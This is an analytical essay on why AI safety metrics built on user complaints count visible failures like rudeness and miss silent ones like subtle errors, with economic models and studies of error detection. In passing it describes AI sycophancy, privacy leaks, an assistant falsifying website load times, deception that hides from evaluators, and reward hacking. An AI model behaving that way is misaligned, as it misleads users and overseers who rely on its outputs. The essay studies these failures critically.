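# Safety metrics that count visible failures and miss silent ones

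## Visible and silent failures, and how each one reaches a safety metric

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude measure safety partly by tracking complaints per million conversations, thumbs-down clicks, and offensive answers reported by staff. These are noticed-failure metrics, because they include only the failures that users or staff noticed. They cover some failures far better than others, because almost anyone can tell when a chatbot is rude, but far fewer people can tell when it is wrong about a medicine.

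### From the event to the number

A general-purpose assistant might call a man an idiot when he asks for help with a cover letter. It might also give a wrong answer to a woman who takes ibuprofen for back pain and asks whether she can safely start an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. In calm, orderly prose, with what look like references, it tells her there are no major interactions, but taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists this mistake in a catalogue of language model errors, next to an answer that played down a risk of serious haemorrhage as "a small added bleeding risk (like easier bruising)".

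Before either failure changes anything at the company, someone has to notice it and complain, click thumbs-down or write back in protest. The company then has to categorize the report and add it to a total. Finally, managers have to look at the totals and decide what the engineers will work on next.

The insult passes each step easily. The man needs no training to recognise it, he has a motive to react, and whoever sorts the complaints will know how to classify it. If the man closes the window without complaining, an automatic filter for abusive language may still catch it.

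The failure in the drug answer goes uncounted because the woman doesn't notice it. She asked because she did not know the answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, makes the general point that lay people have few independent grounds for checking a medical recommendation, so they depend more on whatever the system suggests and are less able to detect bad advice. She may well click thumbs-up because the answer was quick, clear and reassuring, and the company then counts the failure as a success. If she has a bleed four months later, she may not connect it with the conversation. A doctor who does will probably write to a medicines regulator, and that report does not show up among the assistant's thumbs-down clicks. The French regulator, ANSM, takes reports of adverse effects and warns the public in *Médicaments et traitements* that an AI's advice on medicines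 can be dangerous.

A little arithmetic shows how much the noticing matters. For any one kind of failure, the number of reports that a company can expect is

reports = N × p × d × r

where N is the number of conversations, p is the prevalence (the share of all interactions in which this kind of failure occurs), d is the detection rate (of the failures that occur, the share that a given observer finds, in this case the user), and r is the share of noticed failures that users bother to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insults and wrong drug answers each occur in 0.1% of a million conversations, so that there are 1,000 of each. Users notice 90% of the insults and 2% of the drug errors, and report one in ten of whatever they notice. The company receives 90 complaints about insults and two about drug advice. A manager with only those totals cannot tell whether drug errors are rare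 or whether users rarely spot them.

Reporting rates are low. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. But a low r does little harm by itself. If users noticed every kind of failure equally well and reported one in ten of each kind, the totals would be too small but their proportions would still be right. The proportions become wrong when d or r differs from one kind of failure to another.

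User reports can also become tests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for teams that build AI products, advises them to turn the failures in their bug tracker and support queue into test cases, and to set priorities by the impact on users. The advice is sensible, but it means that the insult becomes a test that the team runs again on later versions, while the drug answer produces no test. The guide describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected", adds that users rarely explain what went wrong, and warns against relying mainly on users to catch problems. It also says that feedback skews towards severe issues. But users can judge severity only by what they see at the time, and the woman saw a helpful answer, so this skew is unlikely to lead to a report of the drug error.

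### What counts as silent

A visible failure is one that the people affected notice and react to, for example by complaining, correcting the system or rating it down. A silent failure draws no such reaction. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call silent failures "invisible" and sort conversations by what the user did. A failure is visible if the user corrected the assistant, showed frustration or repeated the original request. It is invisible if the user missed it or did not react to it, and the user may even have thanked the assistant. A mixed conversation contains both, as in their example of a user who corrects a factual error but does not notice that the assistant has dropped a requirement. Of the failures they identified in a large set of ChatGPT conversations, 79% were invisible.

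Because the definition depends on the user's reaction, an error counts as a silent failure if the user notices it and leaves without reporting it. The boundary is unclear here, since leaving is a kind of response, and a company that tracks how many users return may detect some of these departures. In the transcript, though, a conversation the user gave up on can look much like one that ended because the user got what they wanted.

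Whether a failure is silent also depends on the observer. A pharmacist would spot the ibuprofen error in seconds, but a filter for abusive language would pass it every time. The same filter may miss a sarcastic put-down that the user feels keenly. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes cases in which feedback led a model to repair a fault, but a second model, acting as grader, failed to prefer the repaired answer. A failure can therefore be silent to the machine and obvious to the person, or the reverse. Unless the text names another observer, "silent" means silent to the people affected.

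A silent failure can still cause serious harm. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital. The case came to light there, not through a complaint about the answer.

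The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy died after cutting down her medication with the chatbot's help. Her parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT misled her, and the case is still before the court. She averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, so whatever the court decides, a metric that treats heavy use as a sign of quality would have counted her among the product's most satisfied customers.

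Silent failures need not be rare either, since a low count of reports is consistent with any prevalence if the detection rate d is small enough. In most silent failures, nobody is hiding anything. The risk of taking an SSRI with ibuprofen is well documented, but the woman had no reason to look it up.

### Four kinds of silent failure

Failures go unremarked for different reasons, and four kinds deserve separate treatment because the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

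Subtle errors are wrong answers that look right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues created some deliberately for their experiments. In one example, the correct answer is a database command that deletes the accounts of inactive users. The altered version leaves out the condition about inactivity, so it deletes every account. An experienced programmer would notice the problem, but a beginner would paste the command in without complaint because he lacks the knowledge to see anything wrong. By the time he finds out, when the accounts vanish, he may already have rated the answer.

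Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. For example, a user describes a plan to put their savings into a café with no customers within walking distance, and the assistant calls it bold and well thought out. The user likes the answer, so they don't complain. Expertise doesn't fully prevent this, because experts enjoy praise for their own work too. Sycophancy can become visible if it is crude enough. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

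In a contextual leak, private information goes to someone who, by the norms of the situation, should not have it. For example, an assistant has access to a woman's calendar and email. When her manager asks why she missed a meeting, the assistant replies on her behalf that she was at a fertility clinic. The reply is true and polite. However much she knows about privacy, she won't complain about a message she never sees, and the manager has no particular reason to tell her about it.

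Strategic behaviour is misleading or rule-breaking conduct that serves one of the model's goals, and it may depend on whether the model treats its situation as a test. In an example from the essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a user asks an AI system to make a website load faster, and the system instead writes software that falsifies the loading times. The user is satisfied because the displayed times have improved, although the website is no faster.

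The same essay explains why this kind is hard to count. If researchers change how they train a model and then find fewer cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when someone would catch it. The essay calls the lower number "just a statement about what we're noticing". By contrast, it lists toxic language among the things that developers can test for fairly easily.

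### Where developers get their numbers

User complaints are only one source of information about a model. A fair account has to include the others, only some of which depend on a user noticing the failure.

Training itself depends on judgments of quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate an assistant's answers, and developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The assistant then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the traditional version, the raters are trained annotators with written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant at Meta that learns from ordinary users' heart reactions. In both versions, an error that people overlook doesn't lower an answer's rating,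 and if the error makes the answer more pleasing, training can reward it.

User feedback can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click, or implicit. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies implicit feedback within the conversation, as when a user rephrases a question or objects to the answer. Companies can also look at whether users keep chatting or return the next day. User approval here means favourable feedback of either kind, taken as a sign of quality: high ratings, thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and continued use.

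In an offline evaluation, developers run a fixed set of test prompts on a model before release and grade the answers by a set rule. This needs no real user, so it can catch the ibuprofen error if somebody thought to include the question and knew the correct answer. That condition is harder to meet if the team draws its questions from past complaints.

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. This method is good at showing which version people like better. But if one version makes twice as many drug errors and users can't see them, the thumbs ratings won't reveal the difference.

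AI judges are language models that grade or search the outputs of other models. They can read far more conversations than any human team and look for failures that no user reacted to. Anthropic points out that developers have to check the judges' verdicts against those of human experts. One reason is the disagreement between users and AI graders that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe.

Any safety metric's influence depends on what the company has agreed to do about it. A model must pass release-blocking evaluations before the company may release it, but staff may watch other results closely and still launch. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that its blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, and that it had used tests for hallucination (confident invention of false facts) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. In the same document,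 it committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

### The claim

This suggests a testable hypothesis that when the failures people notice guide work on an AI system, the work gradually shifts towards tone and toxicity and away from silent failures. This can happen without bad faith, since engineers who fix what people complain about, and managers who reward them when complaints fall, are doing what any customer-minded firm would ask. The hypothesis doesn't imply that abuse is trivial or that firms should ignore it.

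This argument could be wrong in several ways. Users may notice more failures than the ibuprofen case suggests, especially in work such as programming, where a mistake often makes the program crash. Rude answers and wrong answers may share causes, so that fixing one reduces the other. Offline evaluations, expert reviewers and AI judges may find enough of the failures users miss for a company to set its priorities correctly. Testing these possibilities requires estimates of how often each kind of failure occurs and how often anyone notices it, along with a record of what developers then fixed.

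## What happens when a team lowers the number of noticed failures

Suppose a company tells its safety team to halve the number of user reports within six months. Some ways of reaching that target would prevent a lot of harm to users, but at least one would prevent none.

### Reports and harm

Each kind of failure has its own prevalence p, detection rate d and severity s, where severity means the average harm that one failure of that kind does. Assume for simplicity that users report every failure they notice. Over N conversations, with the kinds of failure numbered 1, 2 and so on,

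reports = N × (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …)

harm = N × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …)

The two lines differ only in how they weight each kind of failure: the top line uses how often users notice it, and the bottom line uses how much it hurts them. Preventing one failure of kind 1 therefore lowers the expected number of reports by d₁ and the harm by s₁.

Now take two fixes that cost the same. If they prevent equal numbers of failures, a team that goes by reports will choose correctly as long as users notice the more harmful kind more often. But fixes usually differ in size. Say that fix A prevents a failures of kind 1 and fix B prevents b failures of kind 2. Fix A removes more reports if a × d₁ is larger than b × d₂, and it removes more harm if a × s₁ is larger than b × s₂. These two tests agree for every possible a and b only if d₁/d₂ equals s₁/s₂. So the count puts equally expensive fixes of any size in the right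 order only if detection is proportional to severity. If one failure does ten times the harm of another, users have to notice it ten times as often. (If they also report some kinds more readily than others, d × r takes the place of d.)

This condition is hard to meet because no detection rate can exceed 100%. If a dangerous drug error does a thousand times the harm of an insult, users would have to miss at least 999 of every thousand insults for detection rates to be proportional to harm.

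### Three ways to remove 600 reports

The numbers in this example are invented. In a million conversations, an assistant gives 2,000 rude replies (0.2%) and makes 30,000 subtle errors (3%). Users notice 60% of the rude replies and 4% of the errors, so the company receives 1,200 reports of each. In this example, a rude reply and an error do equal harm.

| Change | Failures prevented | Reports removed | Failures remaining |
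|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the rude replies | 1,000 | 600 | 31,000 |
| Halve the subtle errors | 15,000 | 600 | 17,000 |
| Make errors sound surer, so that users notice half as many | 0 | 600 | 32,000 |

Each change takes the total from 2,400 reports to 1,800, so a manager who sees only the total cannot tell the changes apart. The team, however, knows which is easiest. If it can prevent 1,000 failures of either kind in a month, a month spent on rudeness removes 600 reports and a month spent on errors removes 40. Preventing a rude reply therefore lowers the total fifteen times as much as preventing an error, which would be the right weighting if a rude reply did fifteen times as much harm.

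A team can cause the change in the bottom row without intending to. It might cut phrases such as "I'm not certain" because users find them tiresome, and users would then question fewer of the wrong answers. Reports fall when either p or d falls, but harm depends on p alone, so a drop in reports is evidence of progress only if the team knows that d stayed the same. Harm per error may even rise, since people are more likely to act on advice that sounds certain.

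The 4% is made up, but low detection rates are realistic. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer a sample of the prompts from their ChatGPT conversations, the models failed far less often, but most of the failures were still invisible.

The skew can correct itself if the team eliminates rudeness, because all the remaining reports are then about errors and the team turns to those. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, an account of Microsoft's system for collecting crash reports, describes something similar with Windows: as programmers fixed the most frequent errors, the remaining ones moved to the top of the list. The process is less reliable for an AI assistant. It requires the supply of visible failures to run out, and a new model or feature can bring new ones. It also requires d to be well above zero for every kind of failure. A contextual leak that the user never sees will not reach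 the top of the list however many other problems the team solves. Even when errors do reach the top, making the wrong answers sound more certain removes reports as effectively as correcting them.

The economics paper *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion, which is this kind of mismatch, and their risk, which is roughly noise. A company with millions of conversations can average away much of the noise, but collecting more data doesn't remove the distortion. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) builds on Baker's work by treating the weights in the measure and the true values as two vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the weights are proportional to the values.

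Budde's model assumes that employees don't mind risk and that the cost of effort rises with its square. Under these assumptions, the squared cosine is the share of the attainable net benefit that the employer gets from the best bonus based on that measure. In the invented example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.04 and the true values are equal, so the squared cosine is about 0.57. If the two kinds of failure were equally hard to prevent, staff would put fifteen times as much effort into preventing rudeness as into preventing errors, and the company would lose about 43% of the attainable benefit.

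### Rewarding the work that can be measured

A failure count starts to distort a team's work when pay, promotion or praise depends on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard analysis of this situation. In its model, an employee divides attention among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy results for some of the tasks, not the attention itself, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to those results. The employee weighs the expected pay against the burden of the effort and the risk of an uncertain income. For their main results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that this burden depends only on total attention, so an extra hour on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome. They also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

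Suppose a job is worthless unless the employee does one task that can't be measured. Any bonus on the measured task then draws all of the employee's attention away from the vital one, so the best contract is a flat wage, even if the employee doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. Delays are common and the clause would be easy to write, but a builder who hurried to earn the bonus might neglect details that the homeowner has no good way to measure.

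In the more general version the tasks need not compete so completely. Apart from a divisor that accounts for risk, the best bonus on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the employee does more of it. The bonus should shrink, possibly below zero, if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and grow if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

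For a safety team, much depends on the sign of C₁₂, which shows whether the two kinds of work compete or help each other. Rewriting the assistant's refusals and checking its drug advice require the same engineers, annotators and computing time, which suggests competition. But a tool that lets engineers replay and search conversations would help with both. The model doesn't determine the sign, and it isn't evidence that AI companies tie anyone's pay to complaint counts. Where they don't, the model gives a reason for optimism, since employees on a flat wage are indifferent between tasks over a certain range and willing to follow the employer's priorities. The model predicts neglect of silent failures where rewards for reducing visible ones are strong and the two kinds of work compete.

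Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose a remedy in which one employee does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the hard-to-measure tasks under weaker ones. An AI company could make one group responsible for complaints and have a separate group search for silent failures without judging it by a count. They caution that some tasks are hard to separate, such as producing a lot and producing it well. Tone and accuracy may be another such pair, because both come from the same training, and the complaints group could make errors harder to notice while trying to reduce complaints.

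People can also raise a score directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. The scores were then less informative about what her students knew, much as the complaint count is less informative once errors sound more confident.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to the AI system itself. They treat it as if it divided a limited amount of effort among many qualities of an answer, only some of which evaluators score. Training partly steers its behaviour towards higher scores. They prove that the system never puts more effort into the unscored qualities than its designers would want, and generally puts in less. They present this as inevitable under any training method, but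 their model assumes that each quality depends only on the effort put into it. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where improving one quality also improves another, as might happen with accuracy and good manners.

Their argument about tools doesn't depend on it. An assistant with 10 tools has 45 pairs of tools that might interact badly, and one with 100 tools has 4,950. Unless the company's spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs that interact, the share of qualities that anyone checks falls towards zero.

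### Optimising an incomplete target

Paying less attention to silent failures does not necessarily make them worse. In the invented example, a team that spent all its time on rudeness would leave the 30,000 errors unchanged. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when neglect does make things worse. Other theorists have studied human raters who see only part of what a model does.

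Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the world as a list of attributes, each of which makes people better off when it rises. Because resources are limited, the attributes cannot all rise indefinitely. A machine is given a proxy, a target that includes some of the attributes and omits the rest, and it raises the proxy as far as it can. Their simplest result is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

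Their example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each attribute. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the system ends with about 7.1 on each and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1. Total value may rise at first, while the included attributes still have room to improve, but then it falls.

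A loss of 5.9 is bad but not catastrophic. The stronger theorem, that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually drives total value below any given level, requires two further conditions. First, states of the world far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, so that no attribute can grow forever while total value stays acceptable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

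The theorem applies partly to safety teams. Shortening answers to please impatient users may remove warnings, in which case tone and safety both depend on the limited length of the answer. But a team that reduces complaints for two quarters optimises far less than a machine that never stops, and it may still be in the early period when total value rises. The theorem also concerns attributes that the proxy leaves out completely. Complaint counts more or less leave out contextual leaks, but they give subtle errors a small weight. Adding the missing attributes to the target may still not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to systems whose objectives include all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies can still exist.

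Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm. If the machine must leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, any improvement in a suitably built proxy is a true improvement. People can also revise the proxy often, each time including the attributes that matter most then, provided the machine changes things slowly and wastes nothing. A company could approximate the first remedy by rejecting any change to tone that makes the assistant less accurate on a fixed set of questions, and the second by reviewing its metrics every few months. Both require someone to measure the failures that users don't notice.

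### Where counting reports works

Windows is the best case for report counts. Microsoft's software automatically detects crashes and similar faults, asks the user for permission to send a report, and groups reports that probably share a cause. Programmers start with the largest groups to fix the bugs that affect the most people, "not just the bugs hit by the loudest customers". About 60 servers can handle more than 100 million reports a day. The Windows Vista team fixed 5,000 bugs that the system found in trial versions, after the code had already gone through extensive automated analysis. The method works because the software can detect a crash no matter who is using the computer, which makes d high and nearly equal across crashes. The system would miss a spreadsheet that adds up a column wrongly without crashing, and Microsoft describes the system as an addition to its other testing.

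User reports about AI systems can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a bug in its programming assistant that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning. The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, but users noticed that the assistant had become forgetful and repetitive. In the same period, weeks of internal testing found no problem with an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop in performance. A company that ignored complaints and relied on its offline evaluations would have kept both faults for longer.

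Even so, complaints can be slow to reveal a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Users complained early that month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation and opened an investigation only in late August. In the worst hour of 31 August, the fault affected 16% of that model's requests. Another of the three bugs sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which any reader would notice.

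Outside software, detection partly follows severity. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, estimated how quickly New Yorkers report problems with street trees. In Manhattan, a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days, compared with 111 days for a less risky problem with roots, sewers or pavements. But city inspectors point out that root and sewer problems are often underground, so some of the fiftyfold gap comes from visibility rather than danger. Reporting also depends on who lives nearby, so the same hazardous tree would have gone unreported for 4.3 days in Queens.

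Doctors often know that a drug reaction is serious and still don't report it. Swedish hospital doctors named severity as the most important reason to report a reaction, yet *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* cites a study of five Swedish hospitals in which the reporting rate for serious reactions was 14%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, over six years. The main problem here is a low r, the share of noticed failures that people report, so making the failures more obvious would not have helped much.

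A report count is therefore a reasonable guide to priorities among failures that users notice and report about equally often and that do similar harm, such as crashes and frozen screens. It can also track a single kind of failure over time, as long as the users, the reporting button and the wording of the answers stay much the same. If d and r are constant, a 20% fall in reports means roughly 20% fewer failures. Fixing what users complain about also helps with silent failures when both have the same cause. For example, a bug that makes the assistant forget its earlier reasoning might produce both obvious repetition and subtle mistakes. A team that investigates each new kind of report, without using the totals to rank its work or reward its staff, doesn't need to assume that reports are proportional to failures, only that someone occasionally notices the problem and reports it.

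## How often people notice errors in answers and code

A company can't work out the detection rate d from user complaints, because complaints leave out every failure that nobody noticed. Someone has to find the failures another way and then check how many of them users caught. Some researchers have searched transcripts of real conversations for failures. Others have shown people answers or code with known errors and counted how many people spotted them.

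### Failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof took their conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT, mostly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and in exchange let the collectors publish their conversations with identifying details removed. Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable from the English transcripts, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest.

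Checking a transcript properly can take a lot of research, for example if the user is debugging a complex program, so AI models did the work in two stages. First, three models read each transcript and tagged it with up to 63 signals. Fifty concern the assistant, such as a factual error or a self-contradiction, and 13 concern the user, such as a correction or thanks. Then a model that saw only a short summary of the tags decided whether the conversation contained a failure, whether the failure was visible, silent or a mixture, and which of eight patterns it fitted.

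To test the method, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each carry out the second stage on 10,000 transcripts. The two models agreed on 94% of the failure labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84.

These figures are less reassuring because both models worked from the same summaries. When each worked from the transcripts independently, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62. Kappa was only 0.42 for whether a conversation was free of failures. The models also disagreed a good deal in the first stage about which answers contained a factual error (kappa 0.49). The broad proportions are more trustworthy than any single label, but all of the agreement figures compare one model with another, so they can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

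Opus found a failure in 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations. The failure was visible in 7,632 of those (12%), silent in 49,368 (79%) and mixed in 5,557 (9%). A monitoring system that looked only for complaints, corrections and signs of annoyance would therefore have flagged about 21% of the conversations that went wrong.

The most common pattern is the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing although the assistant hasn't done what they asked. The second is the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant competently answers a question the user didn't ask. A user might want help deciding whether to appeal against a parking fine and get a well-written letter of appeal. The third is the "confidence trap", in which the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete certainty, often with precise details and real-sounding sources, and the user accepts it. Each of these patterns was more common than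 visible failure, although one conversation can fit several.

Visible failures were most over-represented in software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to code being easy to check and programmers being inclined to object. Silent mismatches clustered in creative writing, and confident errors clustered in factual subjects. Potts and Sudhof warn that their measure of over-representation can exaggerate small differences, and the contrasts between subjects are weaker in the raw proportions.

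### What the 79% measures

The silent failures include those that users noticed but didn't mention before leaving, as may have happened in many of the walkaways. The transcripts therefore give an estimate of d × r from the earlier formula, where r now means the share of noticed failures that the user mentions in the conversation. The detection rate d could be much higher than 21%, so we can't conclude that users miss four failures out of five.

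A complaint count misses both the failures that users noticed but didn't report and the failures they never noticed. A company can learn more about the first kind by asking users, perhaps with one question at the end, but asking won't reveal the second kind.

In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote one message, got one answer and left, so the transcript could not show a reaction. The silent share falls from 79% to 50% when only longer conversations are counted. Even the 50% is partly a product of the method, because no transcript shows what the user thought of the last answer.

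The overall failure rate of 63% depends on how strict the AI annotators were. Their list of problem signals includes going ahead without asking a clarifying question and giving users more than they asked for, though many people wouldn't call either a failure. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) applies a narrower standard, counting only hallucinations, including answers that contradict what the user wrote. It found them in 163 of 400 real conversations, or 41%.

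Potts and Sudhof's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. They report that 41.7% of the original answers failed in a sample of 2,000 single-answer conversations. If that sample was typical, about 26,000 of the 63,000 single-answer conversations contain a failure. Nearly all of the 37,000 longer conversations would then have to contain one to reach the total of 62,557.

The sample of 2,000 comes from the re-run mentioned earlier, in which two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two GPT models (4.1 and 5.4) answered the users' original prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The re-run is good evidence that newer models fail less often, but it can't be used to measure how often people notice failures, because the users never saw the new answers.

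Even the fall in failures may be a little smaller than it looks. Potts and Sudhof think the annotation worked partly because the AI judges were far more capable than the models in WildChat. In the re-run, Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of similarly capable models, so it may have missed some errors.

### Why more complaints can be good news

Some users are much more likely than others to react to a failure. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, applied the same method to 26,958 conversations from a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025, and had a model rate each user's skill with AI on a four-level scale. Most of their analysis covers the 20,969 conversations left after they removed two unusual batches: a viral prompt for writing image descriptions and a stream of messages that seems to come from a bot in a gaming chat.

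Failures occurred in 24% of the conversations of the least skilled users and in 64% of those of the most skilled. Among the least skilled, 12% of the failures were visible and 86% silent. Among the most skilled, 59% were visible and 22% silent. Multiplying these figures gives the number of conversations of each kind per hundred:

| Users | Visible failure | Silent failure | Mixed | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
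| Least skilled | 3 | 21 | under 1 | 76 |
| Most skilled | 38 | 14 | 12 | 36 |

Fewer of the most skilled users' conversations ended in a purely silent failure, even though a count of complaints would make the assistant look about thirteen times worse for them than for the least skilled users. The most skilled users gave the assistant harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the least skilled. They also questioned its answers, asked for changes, and more often recovered part of what they wanted after something went wrong. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for the conversation's length, complexity and subject, greater skill was still associated with more success and more visible failures, whereas harder tasks made failures less visible.

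The link between skill and visibility is partly circular, however, because the model rated each user's skill from the same transcript. It rated users higher for refining answers over several turns and lower for accepting them passively, so a user who objects to a wrong answer makes the failure visible and also gets a better skill rating. The study doesn't show that teaching beginners to use AI would make them catch more errors, though that seems likely.

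However skill is measured, complaints rise when users notice more errors. The hypothetical assistant in the previous section makes 30,000 subtle errors in a million conversations, and users notice 4% of them. Suppose the company adds links to sources and users now notice 8%. Reports of errors double from 1,200 to 2,400, although the assistant makes no more errors than before, and another 1,200 people know not to rely on what it told them. A manager who had promised to reduce complaints would be tempted to remove the links.

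In the WildChat data, the share of conversations with the least skilled users grew over time, while the share with the most skilled stayed small. If most of a company's new customers are beginners, its complaints per conversation could fall even if its product hasn't improved.

### Known faults in code

Experiments can estimate d more accurately than transcripts can, because the researchers know where the errors are and ask everyone to look for them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a fictional TV company's sales. An AI model had written and run the code, and the participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results. Each analysis had at least one flaw known to the researchers. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. The three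 best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

The participants did not find any flaw consistently. Only one person found many of the flaws, and nobody found some of those that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it looked for the best marketing plan only within ranges that the company had already tried. All ten missed this, although it takes no technical knowledge to think of spending more on advertising than ever before. Most also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored the holidays, which marketing people might be expected to know about. In general, they were better at spotting faulty logic than omissions.

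The way the account was presented affected how many people noticed the pricing error. When Virk and Liu split it into clearly separate steps and showed it to new participants, eight out of nine noticed the error. When they also listed alternative methods for each step, only four out of nine did, possibly because the extra technical detail distracted them. With groups this small, a couple of attentive people could change these results a lot.

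Programmers can read the code itself, which should help them notice errors. The largest recent experiment with professionals did not measure how many bugs they found. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Most of the code came from earlier studies of code review rather than from an AI. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty code, and partway through the researchers made at least one comment compulsory. Telling the engineers that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings. But they rated the same code as lower in quality and less secure when the label named a junior author, so even experienced reviewers relied partly on the author's seniority.

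*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a small observational study of 14 developers coding with AI assistants. Most of them said they did not fully trust AI with security, yet none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out. This gap between what they said and what they did appeared at every level of experience.

Many programmers don't read AI-written code closely before running it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, of whom 25% said they read every line first and 30% said they skim the code or run it straight away. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully said this happened less often. These answers rely on memory and can include only the bugs that were eventually found.

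Software had the most visible failures in WildChat even though programmers miss many errors, probably because a crash gets the user's attention, while a program with a security hole usually runs normally. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) supports this explanation. It ran a security scanner over the code in 48,391 ChatGPT conversations and got warnings for 1,562 of them. In the 1,214 of those that were in English, users often came back to ask for bug fixes, but only six follow-up messages were about secure coding. Some users may have dealt with the security problems elsewhere, and some of the warnings may have been false alarms.

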